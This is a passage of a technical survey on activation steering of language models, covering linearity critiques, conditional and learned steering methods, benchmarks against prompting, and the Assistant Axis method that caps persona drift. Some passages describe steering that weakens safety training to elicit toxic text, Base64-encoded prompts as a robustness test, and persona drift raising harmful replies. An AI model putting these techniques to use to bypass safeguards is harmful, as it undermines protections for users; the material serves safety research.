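*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by John Hewitt of Columbia University (November 2026), challenges the hypothesis more directly. The hypothesis is often taken to include the claims that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. For each claim, Hewitt describes an experiment that gives evidence against it.

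Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector v and four strengths, one for each of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v steers the model towards only the first task, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. Since changing the strength changes the task, increasing the strength must do more than add more of the same concept.

In the second, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer towards a different task. When added together, they steer towards an unrelated third task rather than a mixture of the first two.

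A little arithmetic shows how a network could do this. Feed-forward blocks contain units that stay near zero until their input passes a threshold. In the simplest kind, the output is max(0, x). If s is the size of the push along v, a block can combine three units to compute

max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + max(0, s − 4).

This expression is 0 up to s = 2, rises to 1 at s = 3, and is 0 again from s = 4 onwards, so it responds only to pushes between 2 and 4. Other units could respond to a larger push and trigger a different task. Similarly, if a and b are the sizes of pushes along two vectors, max(0, a + b − 1) is 0 when one push is 1 and the other is 0, but 1 when both are 1. This mechanism is possible but has not been established.

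#### Are the vectors too artificial to count?

Gradient descent can find vectors unlike any the model produces on ordinary text. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore argue that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural and reveal little about how the model represents concepts.

Hewitt disagrees, and sees no reason to regard a difference-of-means vector or a sparse autoencoder's features as more natural than a vector learned by gradient descent. Learned vectors steer better and damage the text less, and an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks naturalness is decisive to define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

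The reply's argument from performance is weaker than its demand for a definition of a natural edit, because a vector can steer a model well even if the model never uses that direction on its own. One possible definition is that a natural edit keeps activations within the range that ordinary text produces. But vectors made by subtracting activations can also fail that test, as the oversized anger vector in GPT-2-XL does.

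Hewitt's experiments undermine any argument that assumes linearity. A vector that makes a model more polite at α = 1 may do something else at α = 5, and two vectors that each work may not work together, so a developer has to test each strength and each combination. Arithmetic with function vectors had already succeeded for capitals but failed for translation. The experiments do not show that ordinary difference-of-means vectors switch tasks as their strength changes, because Hewitt searched for vectors that would do so and nothing about averaging favours them. Hewitt also does not claim that no direction behaves linearly.

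### Switching steering on and off

The simplest way to make an edit depend on the input is to apply it only to some inputs. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else, which an ordinary refusal vector tends to cause. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v produces refusals, and the condition vector c detects the kind of prompt that should trigger them. The edit is

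h' = h + f · αv,

where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To decide, CAST projects the activation h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and the projection. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would switch steering on, and a threshold of 0.7 would leave it off. (In practice, CAST also passes the projection through the tanh function.) Once the condition holds, the model adds v at every later step of the reply.

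Both vectors are principal directions of centred activations. For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and compliant answers, which gave 10,000 contrastive pairs. For the condition vector, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, with harmless instructions. They used a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether similarity should be above or below that threshold.

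In one example, the refusal vector alone made a small Qwen model decline to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition vector added, the model answered, though its first answer was the European Union, which is not a country. It still refused to write a story that glorified suicide. Developers can also combine conditions, so that the model refuses prompts about either hate speech or adult content, or reverse a condition, so that it refuses everything except legal questions.

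Steering only when an input meets a condition prevents needless edits, but it doesn't help if that input needs a different direction. CAST, for example, will apply its behaviour vector to a harmful prompt even if the vector backfires on it.

### Setting the strength from the context

Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), from Hsu and colleagues, replaces the switch with a continuous strength. It keeps a fixed steering vector d of length 1 at each layer and learns a second vector c, called a sensing vector, that computes the strength from the activation:

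h' = h + (c · [h, 1]) d.

The notation [h, 1] means the activation h with a 1 appended, which lets the formula include a constant. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the strength is the same for all inputs, as in ordinary steering.

In the four-pair example, d is (−0.71, −0.71), which has the same direction as the difference of means. With a sensing vector of (0.71, 0.71, −1.41), the strength is about 1.41 at (4, 0) and 0 at (2, 0). CLAS therefore leaves (2, 0), which already shows the wanted behaviour, unchanged. But (4, 0) still moves to (3, −1), as it does with contrastive activation addition, because adjusting the strength does not correct the direction.

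Hsu and colleagues froze the model and trained the sensing vectors on ten prompts, adjusting them to make completions that showed the wanted behaviour more likely. They used the same ten examples in a grid search to choose the strength for ordinary steering. The table gives average accuracy over 11 tasks with difference-of-means vectors. DSAS, another adaptive method, multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a probe that detects when to steer.

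| Model | Fixed strength | DSAS | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |

DSAS does no better than a fixed strength overall, so letting the strength vary is not enough. CLAS learns how strongly to steer by training on the text the model should produce, while the DSAS probe learns only to recognise a concept. CLAS also learns a separate strength for each layer, whereas the fixed method in this comparison uses one strength for all layers. Some of CLAS's gain over the fixed method may come from these per-layer strengths and not from adapting to the context.

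The benefit of CLAS depends on the task. With vectors from a more elaborate probe, it raised average accuracy from 58.5% to 93.8% on avoiding repetition and from 42% to 76% on step-by-step mathematics. It made almost no difference to positive sentiment, and on pompous vocabulary it did worse than a fixed strength (77.0% against 81.8%). Each task had only 50 test prompts, so the smaller differences mean little. Tuning CLAS on Llama 3.1 8B took 195 seconds instead of 3,910, because it doesn't require generating and grading text at every strength.

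A steering strength that changes from token to token can also push parts of one reply in different directions, while a fixed strength can only push the whole reply one way. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to fill in a structured record, and CLAS pushed the sentiment of its two fields in opposite directions without breaking the format.

Random directions worked surprisingly well with CLAS. In Qwen, CLAS raised their average score from 32.0% with a fixed strength to 72.4%, above the 65.1% that the probe's direction reached with a fixed strength. In the Llama models, random directions with CLAS stayed below the probe's direction with a fixed strength, but CLAS still raised their scores to roughly double or more. Even changing a single entry of the activation at each layer worked fairly well.

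Much of what CLAS learns must therefore be in the sensing vectors. A random direction represents no concept in particular but can still steer if the strength varies in the right way, so success with CLAS is not evidence that the model represents a behaviour along the steering vector. This bears on Hewitt's point about natural directions. The probe's directions were much better than random ones for detecting concepts, with an average accuracy across layers of 93% to 97%, against 66% to 68%.

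### When a weight edit amounts to steering

An edit to a model's weights can have the same form as CLAS. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W, and someone adds to W the matrix dcᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is d_i c_j. The output becomes

(W + dcᵀ)x = Wx + (c · x)d.

This is the old output plus the fixed vector d, scaled by an amount that depends on the activation. Weakening an existing direction works the same way. If r is a direction of length 1 and y is the layer's output, removing a fraction k of y's component along r gives y − k(r · y)r.

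An experiment from November 2026 seems to fit this description. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports on a blog post in which Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and collaborators had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repair a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to repeat the same fragments of reasoning until it ran out of space. Astra could inspect the small model's weights and read its answers to practice problems, but did no training.

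According to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the parameters of layers 15 and 19 and corrected it by changing 131,072 of about 800 million weights. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
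| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |

If the correction changed each matrix only along that one direction, it amounts to steering with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the activation. This is an inference from the two news articles, neither of which gives the exact change to the matrices. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, the edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

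The gains do not mean Astra added mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops, the same approach brought no significant improvement, because ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. CLAS also improved most over a fixed strength on the repetition task. Looping may be an unusually good target because one fault spoils many different answers and steering in one direction can reduce it.

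### Letting the direction change as well

CAST and CLAS keep the steering direction fixed. *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) lets the direction change with the activation. Clustered steering also does this, as do flow-based methods, which move activations along learned paths.

They first checked whether local directions help. For each activation in Llama 2 7B Chat, they found the 64 nearest activations from desired answers and steered towards their average. With steering vectors of equal length, this improved accuracy on corrigibility and coordination with other AIs more than contrastive activation addition did. It did not help with narcissism, where the single vector had not worked either.

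Their full method, steering vector fields (SVF), trains a small neural network to score activations, with positive scores for the wanted behaviour and negative scores for the unwanted one. If f is the score, the edit is

h' = h + α∇f(h),

where the gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest from h. The direction is therefore different at different points.

A suitable score for the four-pair example is f(x, y) = 8 − x² − y², which is positive for all four wanted activations and negative for all four unwanted ones. Its gradient is (−2x, −2y). At α = 0.25, the edit moves (4, 1) to (2, 0.5) and (0, 5) to (0, 2.5), so both land on their wanted partners, which no single vector could achieve. But it would also move (2, 0.5), which is already where it should be, to (1, 0.25), so the edit still needs a suitable strength even though its direction changes with the input.

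SVF edits several layers at once. A shared matrix maps each layer's activations into one smaller space, with a separate scale and shift for each layer, and a single network scores the results. This is meant to keep the edits at different layers from working against each other. In long replies, SVF recalculates the direction every few tokens.

Li and colleagues tested seven behaviours with multiple-choice questions. RED and BiPO are other methods that learn their edits by training, and the version of contrastive activation addition shown here also edits several layers. The second number in each cell is the share of inputs counted as steerable.

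| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat: accuracy / steerable | Qwen3 14B: accuracy / steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 52.0% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 64.3% / 54.4% | 66.8% / 52.2% |
| RED | 74.2% / 60.0% | 69.6% / 69.7% |
| BiPO | 59.9% / 62.9% | 69.5% / 60.9% |
| SVF | 87.2% / 82.2% | 85.1% / 80.1% |

For narcissism in Llama 2, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 90.2%, while contrastive activation addition had no effect. A behaviour that one vector fails to steer may therefore be steerable by other means. But local directions at a single layer had also failed on narcissism, so the gain may come from the coordinated edits across layers, or from the trained network, as much as from the changing direction.

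The advantage is much smaller when Llama 2 writes its own answers. The unsteered model scored 2.20 out of 5 overall, contrastive activation addition 2.30, BiPO 2.82 and SVF 2.86. BiPO did slightly better than SVF at increasing wealth-seeking, corrigibility and untruthfulness, even though it adds the same vector to every activation. Choosing the direction separately for each activation seems to matter less in free text than the multiple-choice results suggest, if training has found a good vector.

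SVF also has a way to combine behaviours without adding their vectors, which Hewitt's second experiment showed can go wrong. It merges the two scores into one that is high only when both are high:

g = −τ log(e^(−f₁/τ) + e^(−f₂/τ)),

where a smaller τ brings g closer to the lower of the two scores. If f₁ is 2, f₂ is −1 and τ is 1, about 95% of the weight goes to the second behaviour, the one still missing. Steering Llama 2 towards both wealth-seeking and an interest in science gave an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 51.8% for contrastive activation addition. RED reached 75.2%, so most of that gain was available without a direction that changes with the activation.

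## Steering measured against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a politer model can ask for politeness in the prompt or fine-tune the model on polite examples, so steering methods should be measured against both. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on the same tasks. Prompting performed best, fine-tuning came second, and most steering methods were far behind.

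### How AxBench works

Each AxBench task combines a concept with an unrelated instruction. If the concept is baseball and the instruction is to write a poem, the model has to work baseball into the poem. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, both trained to follow instructions.

A language model gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of these marks, as in the formula given earlier, and a method's score is the average over all its answers. An answer with no zero marks scores at least 1, so a method that averages 0.2 must have received at least one zero mark on at least 80% of its answers.

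For the prompting entry, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the Gemma model to include the concept. For the steering methods, the strength was chosen separately for each concept, using instructions that were not in the final test. The table shows the main results, with activation edits at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
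| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.132 | 0.186 |

When steered with difference-of-means vectors, the smaller model failed completely on one of the three criteria in at least 82% of its answers. Yet the same method was among the best at AxBench's other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept. Ye and colleagues also found that a direction that works well for recognising a concept can work poorly for producing it.

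Fine-tuning came second only if LoReFT, a member of the ReFT family, counts as fine-tuning rather than steering. LoReFT nearly tied with prompting on the 2B model, but prompting was well ahead of every other method on the 9B model.

The benchmark suits prompting in one respect, since every concept is easy to put into words and both models had been trained to follow instructions. But most things a developer would want from a chat model are also easy to put into words.

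### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction d_i and rebuilds the activation as

h ≈ b + Σ z_i d_i,

where b is a constant. Training needs no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by having a language model read texts in which the feature is active. To steer with feature f, a researcher can fix its value at a chosen number α. If the part of h that the autoencoder failed to rebuild is then added back, the result is

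h' = h + (α − z_f) d_f.

This is vector addition with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on how active the feature already is.

The low scores are surprising because the AxBench concepts came from the labels of autoencoder features, so every concept had a matching feature. One likely reason is that a label describes the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the model produces when that feature is amplified. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples did not raise the scores.

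The forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites two studies on other weaknesses of autoencoders. In one, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learned different features. In the other, autoencoders trained on a chat model's activations over ordinary pretraining text missed the refusal direction.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* breaks steering vectors down into autoencoder features, testing 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Either the vectors work without representing their concepts, or the autoencoder's features are a poor guide to what the model represents.

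#### The case for autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders because it relied on poor labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for Gemma 2 9B features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then chose a strength for each feature from 20 values.

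On several forums, the selected features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA had on AxBench and about three times the autoencoder score in the original ranking. Prompting still did better, so the claim in the paper's title that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines" does not extend to prompting, the simplest baseline.

Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the autoencoder was tested on popular forum topics. Prompting scored higher on the forum topics, which suggests they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept, so tuning the strength separately is unlikely to explain the improvement.

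Better feature selection seems to help. Features chosen by the new procedure beat randomly chosen ones even when both kept their original labels. When scored only on expressing the concept, the selected features came close to prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from instruction following and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

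### Three ways to find a vector

The gap between ReFT-r1 and the difference of means shows how much depends on the way a vector is found. Gradient descent starts from an arbitrary vector v and repeatedly adjusts it, with the model frozen, to make example answers more probable. It minimises

−Σ log p(next token of the example | earlier tokens, with v added).

The training therefore rewards the vector for what the model writes, which a difference of means never takes into account.

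On AxBench, ReFT-r1 scored nearly three times as high as the difference of means on the 2B model and twice as high on the 9B model. ReFT-r1 also adapts its steering strength to the activation, so its gain may not come entirely from a better direction. RePS, a later gradient-based method, scored 0.606 on the 2B model and 0.892 on the 9B model. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) groups RePS with other methods that learn steering vectors, and notes that these take more compute to train, have more settings to tune and are harder to interpret.

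Steering vectors are hard to interpret partly because many different vectors have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour is not enough to identify one correct vector. If a vector v makes a model polite and later layers ignore some other direction u, then v + u makes it equally polite. Two researchers could therefore find quite different vectors and each correctly report that theirs makes the model polite.

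The recursive feature machine takes a third approach. It trains a flexible predictor f to tell wanted activations from unwanted ones, then asks which changes to an activation would affect the prediction most. If g_i is the gradient of f at example i, it computes the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ.

The machine uses M to give more weight to differences along influential directions, then retrains the predictor and repeats. The steering vector is the direction along which M is largest. If the gradients at four examples were (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), M would be diag(2, 0.5) and the vector would lie along (1, 0). Its sign is arbitrary, like that of a principal direction.

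Unlike a simple linear classifier, this method can separate the two groups with a curved boundary. But it is still trained to recognise a concept, not to make the model express it, and AxBench shows that success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

### Flow-based steering

Training a new vector for every concept is slow. HyperSteer, introduced in 2025, avoids this with a network that produces a vector from a description of the concept. It matched prompting on concepts from its training data but not on new ones.

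Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which also reads a description but moves each activation in several steps. A trained network computes a velocity v from the current activation h, the time t and the concept c. With N steps and a total time of T, each step is

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c).

Suppose the velocity at (x, y) is (−y, x), with T = 1 and two steps. An activation at (2, 0) has velocity (0, 2), so the first step adds half of that and moves it to (2, 1). The velocity there is (−1, 2), so the second step moves it to (1.5, 2). The path bends because the network recalculates the direction after each step. If the velocity were the same everywhere, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with α = T.

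FLAS uses three steps at layer 20. Its network also takes the activations of earlier tokens as input, so it can move different tokens in different directions. The training data covers about 16,000 concepts, with answers that express each concept but no opposite examples. Training also penalizes the network for moving activations the same way for every concept.

The table compares results on concepts used in training with results on held-out concepts. FLAS used T = 2 throughout, with no tuning for individual concepts.

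| Method | 2B, training concepts | 2B, held-out | 9B, training concepts | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. The result is convincing on the 2B model, where FLAS leads by 0.253 on held-out concepts. On the 9B model the lead is only 0.022, which is smaller than the margin of error for FLAS's score on the 2B model (about ±0.046 at 95% confidence).

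The held-out scores also come from different concepts. Wu and colleagues did not publish their held-out list, so Jin and colleagues drew 100 concepts of their own and took the prompting scores from earlier papers. A difference of 0.022 could easily come from the choice of concepts. FLAS scored 0.960 on Qwen3 4B, but Jin and colleagues compared that with prompting on Gemma 2 2B, which is weak evidence that FLAS beats prompting on Qwen.

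Prompting improved much more than FLAS did between the smaller and the larger Gemma model. If that continues, prompting would overtake FLAS on models only a little larger. Both Gemma models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the best current systems, so the result doesn't show that steering would beat a good prompt on those systems.

#### What makes FLAS work

Jin and colleagues conclude from the paths FLAS takes that effective steering requires curved movements that differ between tokens. The paths do bend, since in a ten-step version the early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the later ones, which mostly pointed in similar directions. The total movements of different tokens had an average similarity of only 0.29.

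FLAS beat prompting on the 2B model even with a single step, scoring 0.837 against 0.762. Two steps raised the score to 0.970 and three to 1.015, so extra steps help but aren't required to beat prompting. Removing the part of the network that uses information from other tokens lowered the score only to 0.969.

The amount of training matters more. In Jin and colleagues' tests, FLAS began to outperform prompting at between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts, and it was still improving at 16,000. Its network has 97.6 million trained parameters on the 2B model, while an ordinary steering vector has 2,304 numbers. FLAS therefore loses much of what made steering attractive, since it needs a large dataset, a long training run for each model and extra computation during generation. A model fine-tuned on the same 16,000 concepts might be a fairer baseline, but the fine-tuning methods in the comparison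 have no held-out scores.

Very strong steering still reduces fluency. At T = 4, twice the normal setting, the 2B model's average fluency score was about 0.85 out of 2.

### Writing summaries

AxBench tests whether models can be made to include unrelated concepts in short answers, which few users want. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on a more practical task, controlling the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. It used difference-of-means vectors built from 100 contrastive pairs and covered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts for each setting.

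The table shows average results for news summaries by the smallest Llama model. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, and a higher topic score means more focus on the chosen topic.

| | Steering at −2 | Steering at −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Steering at 1 | Steering at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
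| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Steering at a strength of 1 had about the same effect as a prompt, and at 2 it had a much larger effect, but only in small models. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective, so the claim in the paper's summary that prompting offers weaker control is too strong.

Prompting also had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. Strong steering damaged them. The model first invented facts that fitted the target, such as good news to make a summary more positive, and at higher strengths it repeated words associated with the target. Invented facts are worse for a reader because they are harder to notice in a fluent summary. Strong steering did less damage to the summaries of larger models.

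Combining steering with prompting worked best. With an encouraging or discouraging prompt, Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of only 0.5, which damaged the text less than the strength of about 1.5 needed with steering alone.

Combining steering with prompting also made it easier to produce toxic text. Moderate steering towards toxicity was not enough on its own to make Llama 3B produce toxic text, but it worked when the prompt also asked for toxicity. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore use steering to weaken the effect of its safety training.

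### Matching a writer's preferences

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 style traits on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each trait, they built a difference-of-means vector from answers to everyday questions, some written with the trait and some without. They tuned the layer and strength on the same kind of question and rejected any setting whose average coherence was below 75 out of 100.

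Even under these favourable conditions, some traits barely appeared or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone were among the easiest traits to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions and the third person were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect a whole text and resemble a model's usual style. This fits most of the results, but rhetorical questions and words in capitals were also easy to produce, even though they affect only parts of a text.

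The researchers then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred badly in both models, but tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because one model rated the original answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the new tasks from −2 to 2.

Real users often have several preferences at once. Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways to combine up to four vectors:

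- removing what the vectors share before adding them
- adding each one at a different layer
- averaging them after scaling each by its own best strength
- averaging them at equal length and applying one strength

With every method, the text expressed the traits much less as the number of vectors grew, and raising the strength to compensate made it less coherent. The best balance had to be found separately for each case. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that steering also becomes less reliable in long texts, where it may damage the output or wear off.

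### Stress tests

Ding and colleagues' FaithSteer-BENCH keeps each method's strength fixed. It tests four ways of finding a vector, including contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI), on eight behaviours, all in multiple-choice form. To pass, a method must control the behaviour on ordinary questions, preserve scores on general tests, and keep most of its effect when the prompt changes.

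Ding and colleagues report full pass-or-fail results for refusal, using CAA and ITI on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the first requirement, even though steering often worked to some extent. In Llama 2 7B Chat, both methods raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77. The requirement combines several thresholds for accuracy, improvement and consistency, so a method can help on average and still fail. On all four models, CAA passed the test of general ability and ITI failed it.

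The robustness results call for more caution. Ding and colleagues changed the prompt by giving the model a role, altering the template, or encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. For hallucination and refusal, the first two changes shifted the target probability by between −0.15 and +0.13. Base64 brought it to between 0.46 and 0.51 in every case.

Ding and colleagues treat the Base64 result as evidence that steering is brittle. But the models may have been unable to read the questions, since a model choosing between two answers at random would score about 0.50. We would need the unsteered models' scores on the same encoded questions to separate the two explanations.

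This affects which combinations pass, because the benchmark measures robustness by the worst result relative to the ordinary one, and Base64 gave the worst result for all eight combinations. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed. Its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of the original, while CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping 66%. CAA had raised the probability more on Gemma (from 0.42) than on Llama (from 0.65). Gemma passed because its steered probability was lower, so a fall to around 0.5 was a smaller proportional loss.

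The evidence from changed roles and templates is more useful. It suggests that a fixed vector often still works when the wording changes, but its effect can shrink or grow enough that developers should test it on the prompts users will actually send.

### When steering may still be the better choice

A large instruction-following model usually needs only a prompt when the request is easy to put into words. A prompt takes seconds to write, whereas a steering vector requires examples and a search for the right layer and strength. Researchers are trying to shorten that search. *Sweep Less, Steer More* chooses layers with d′, the measure of separation described earlier, which requires only the training examples. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a test that takes little compute and is based on the tokens that intermediate activations favour, but it works only when the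 right answer is a single known token.

Steering makes more sense when the model is small and follows instructions poorly, as in the summary experiments. It can also help when a prompt works but not strongly enough, since a weak vector added to a prompt had a larger effect than either alone. Steering may also make sense where instructions are unreliable for other reasons. For example, language vectors worked better than an English instruction at making Llama 3.1 8B answer in other languages.

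Steering strength can also be adjusted in small amounts. Steering with one vector adds about 0.00019% to the computation of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to Stanford NLP's *On representation steering*. A rank-8 LoRA adapter at one layer adds 16 times as much, which is still negligible, so speed is a reason to prefer steering to a long prompt but not to LoRA.

A user can tell a chat model to ignore its system prompt but cannot remove a steering vector by typing, although the user's text may still change the vector's effect. A developer can also use the same vector to detect a behaviour, the task at which the difference of means did well on AxBench. Steering and detection both require access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API rarely provide.

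## The Assistant Axis: intervening only when a chat model drifts

If one vector can both detect a behaviour and steer it, a developer can monitor a model's activations and edit them only when something goes wrong. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to keep chat models in the role of a helpful assistant. Companies train them for this role, but they can play many other characters, or personas, and some conversations draw them towards those. The researchers looked for a direction that separates the assistant from the other characters, then edited activations only when they moved too far from the assistant's end of that direction.

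### Mapping 275 characters

The study used three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and demon, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every model gave 1,200 answers per role. Models sometimes refused a role or kept describing themselves as an AI, so a judge model graded how fully each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers to get one vector per role.

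The principal direction of these vectors is the main way the characters differ. In all three models, it ran from roles such as evaluator, consultant and analyst at one end to ghost, hermit and leviathan at the other. Each model's default activation, recorded when it played no role, lay at the consultant's end. The characters also differ in other ways, and accounting for 70% of the variation between roles took 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

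The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

v = mean activation as the default assistant − mean of the role vectors.

At the middle layer of each model, the difference-of-means vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the principal direction. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the principal direction can represent different things in different models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the principal direction did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

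Steering along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. The direction seems to exist at least partly before chat training, because adding it to base models made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms.

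The axis may not measure exactly what its name suggests. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only for measurement. In that study, steering with sparse autoencoder features that separate assistant replies from stories also moved the model along the axis. A low position may therefore partly mean that the model is writing fiction.

### When models drift, and how much it matters

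Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy and the philosophy of AI. One of three stronger models played the user for up to 15 turns. Coding conversations and most writing conversations stayed near the assistant's end of the axis. Conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness moved well away from it in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

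The model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant persona, while personal disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience pulled it away.

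To test whether position on the axis matters for safety, the researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, recorded its position, and then made a harmful request. They combined 275 roles with 10 questions and followed each combination with 440 harmful requests. Models that started near the assistant end of the axis rarely gave harmful replies. Across all starting points, the correlation between distance from the assistant end and the rate of harmful replies ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

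Much of the rest depends on which character the model adopts. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis is better for detecting that a model has left its usual character than for judging whether the new one is dangerous.

### How activation capping works

Activation capping sets a minimum, τ, for an activation's component along the axis v. If v has length 1, capping takes three steps at each edited layer.

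1. Compute the component ⟨h, v⟩, which is the dot product of the activation h and the axis v.
2. If the component is at least τ, leave h alone.
3. If the component is below τ, add just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

A single formula covers both cases:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 3. The activation (5, 5) has a component of 3 + 4 = 7, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (3, −1) has a component of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, which is 2 below τ. The formula adds 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), and gives (4.2, 0.6). The new component is 2.52 + 0.48 = 3, equal to τ, and the part of the activation at right angles to the axis has not changed.

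The axis must have length 1 for the formula to work. If v were twice as long, (1.2, 1.6), the same activation would have a dot product of 2 with v, and the formula would raise it to 6, past the limit of 3.

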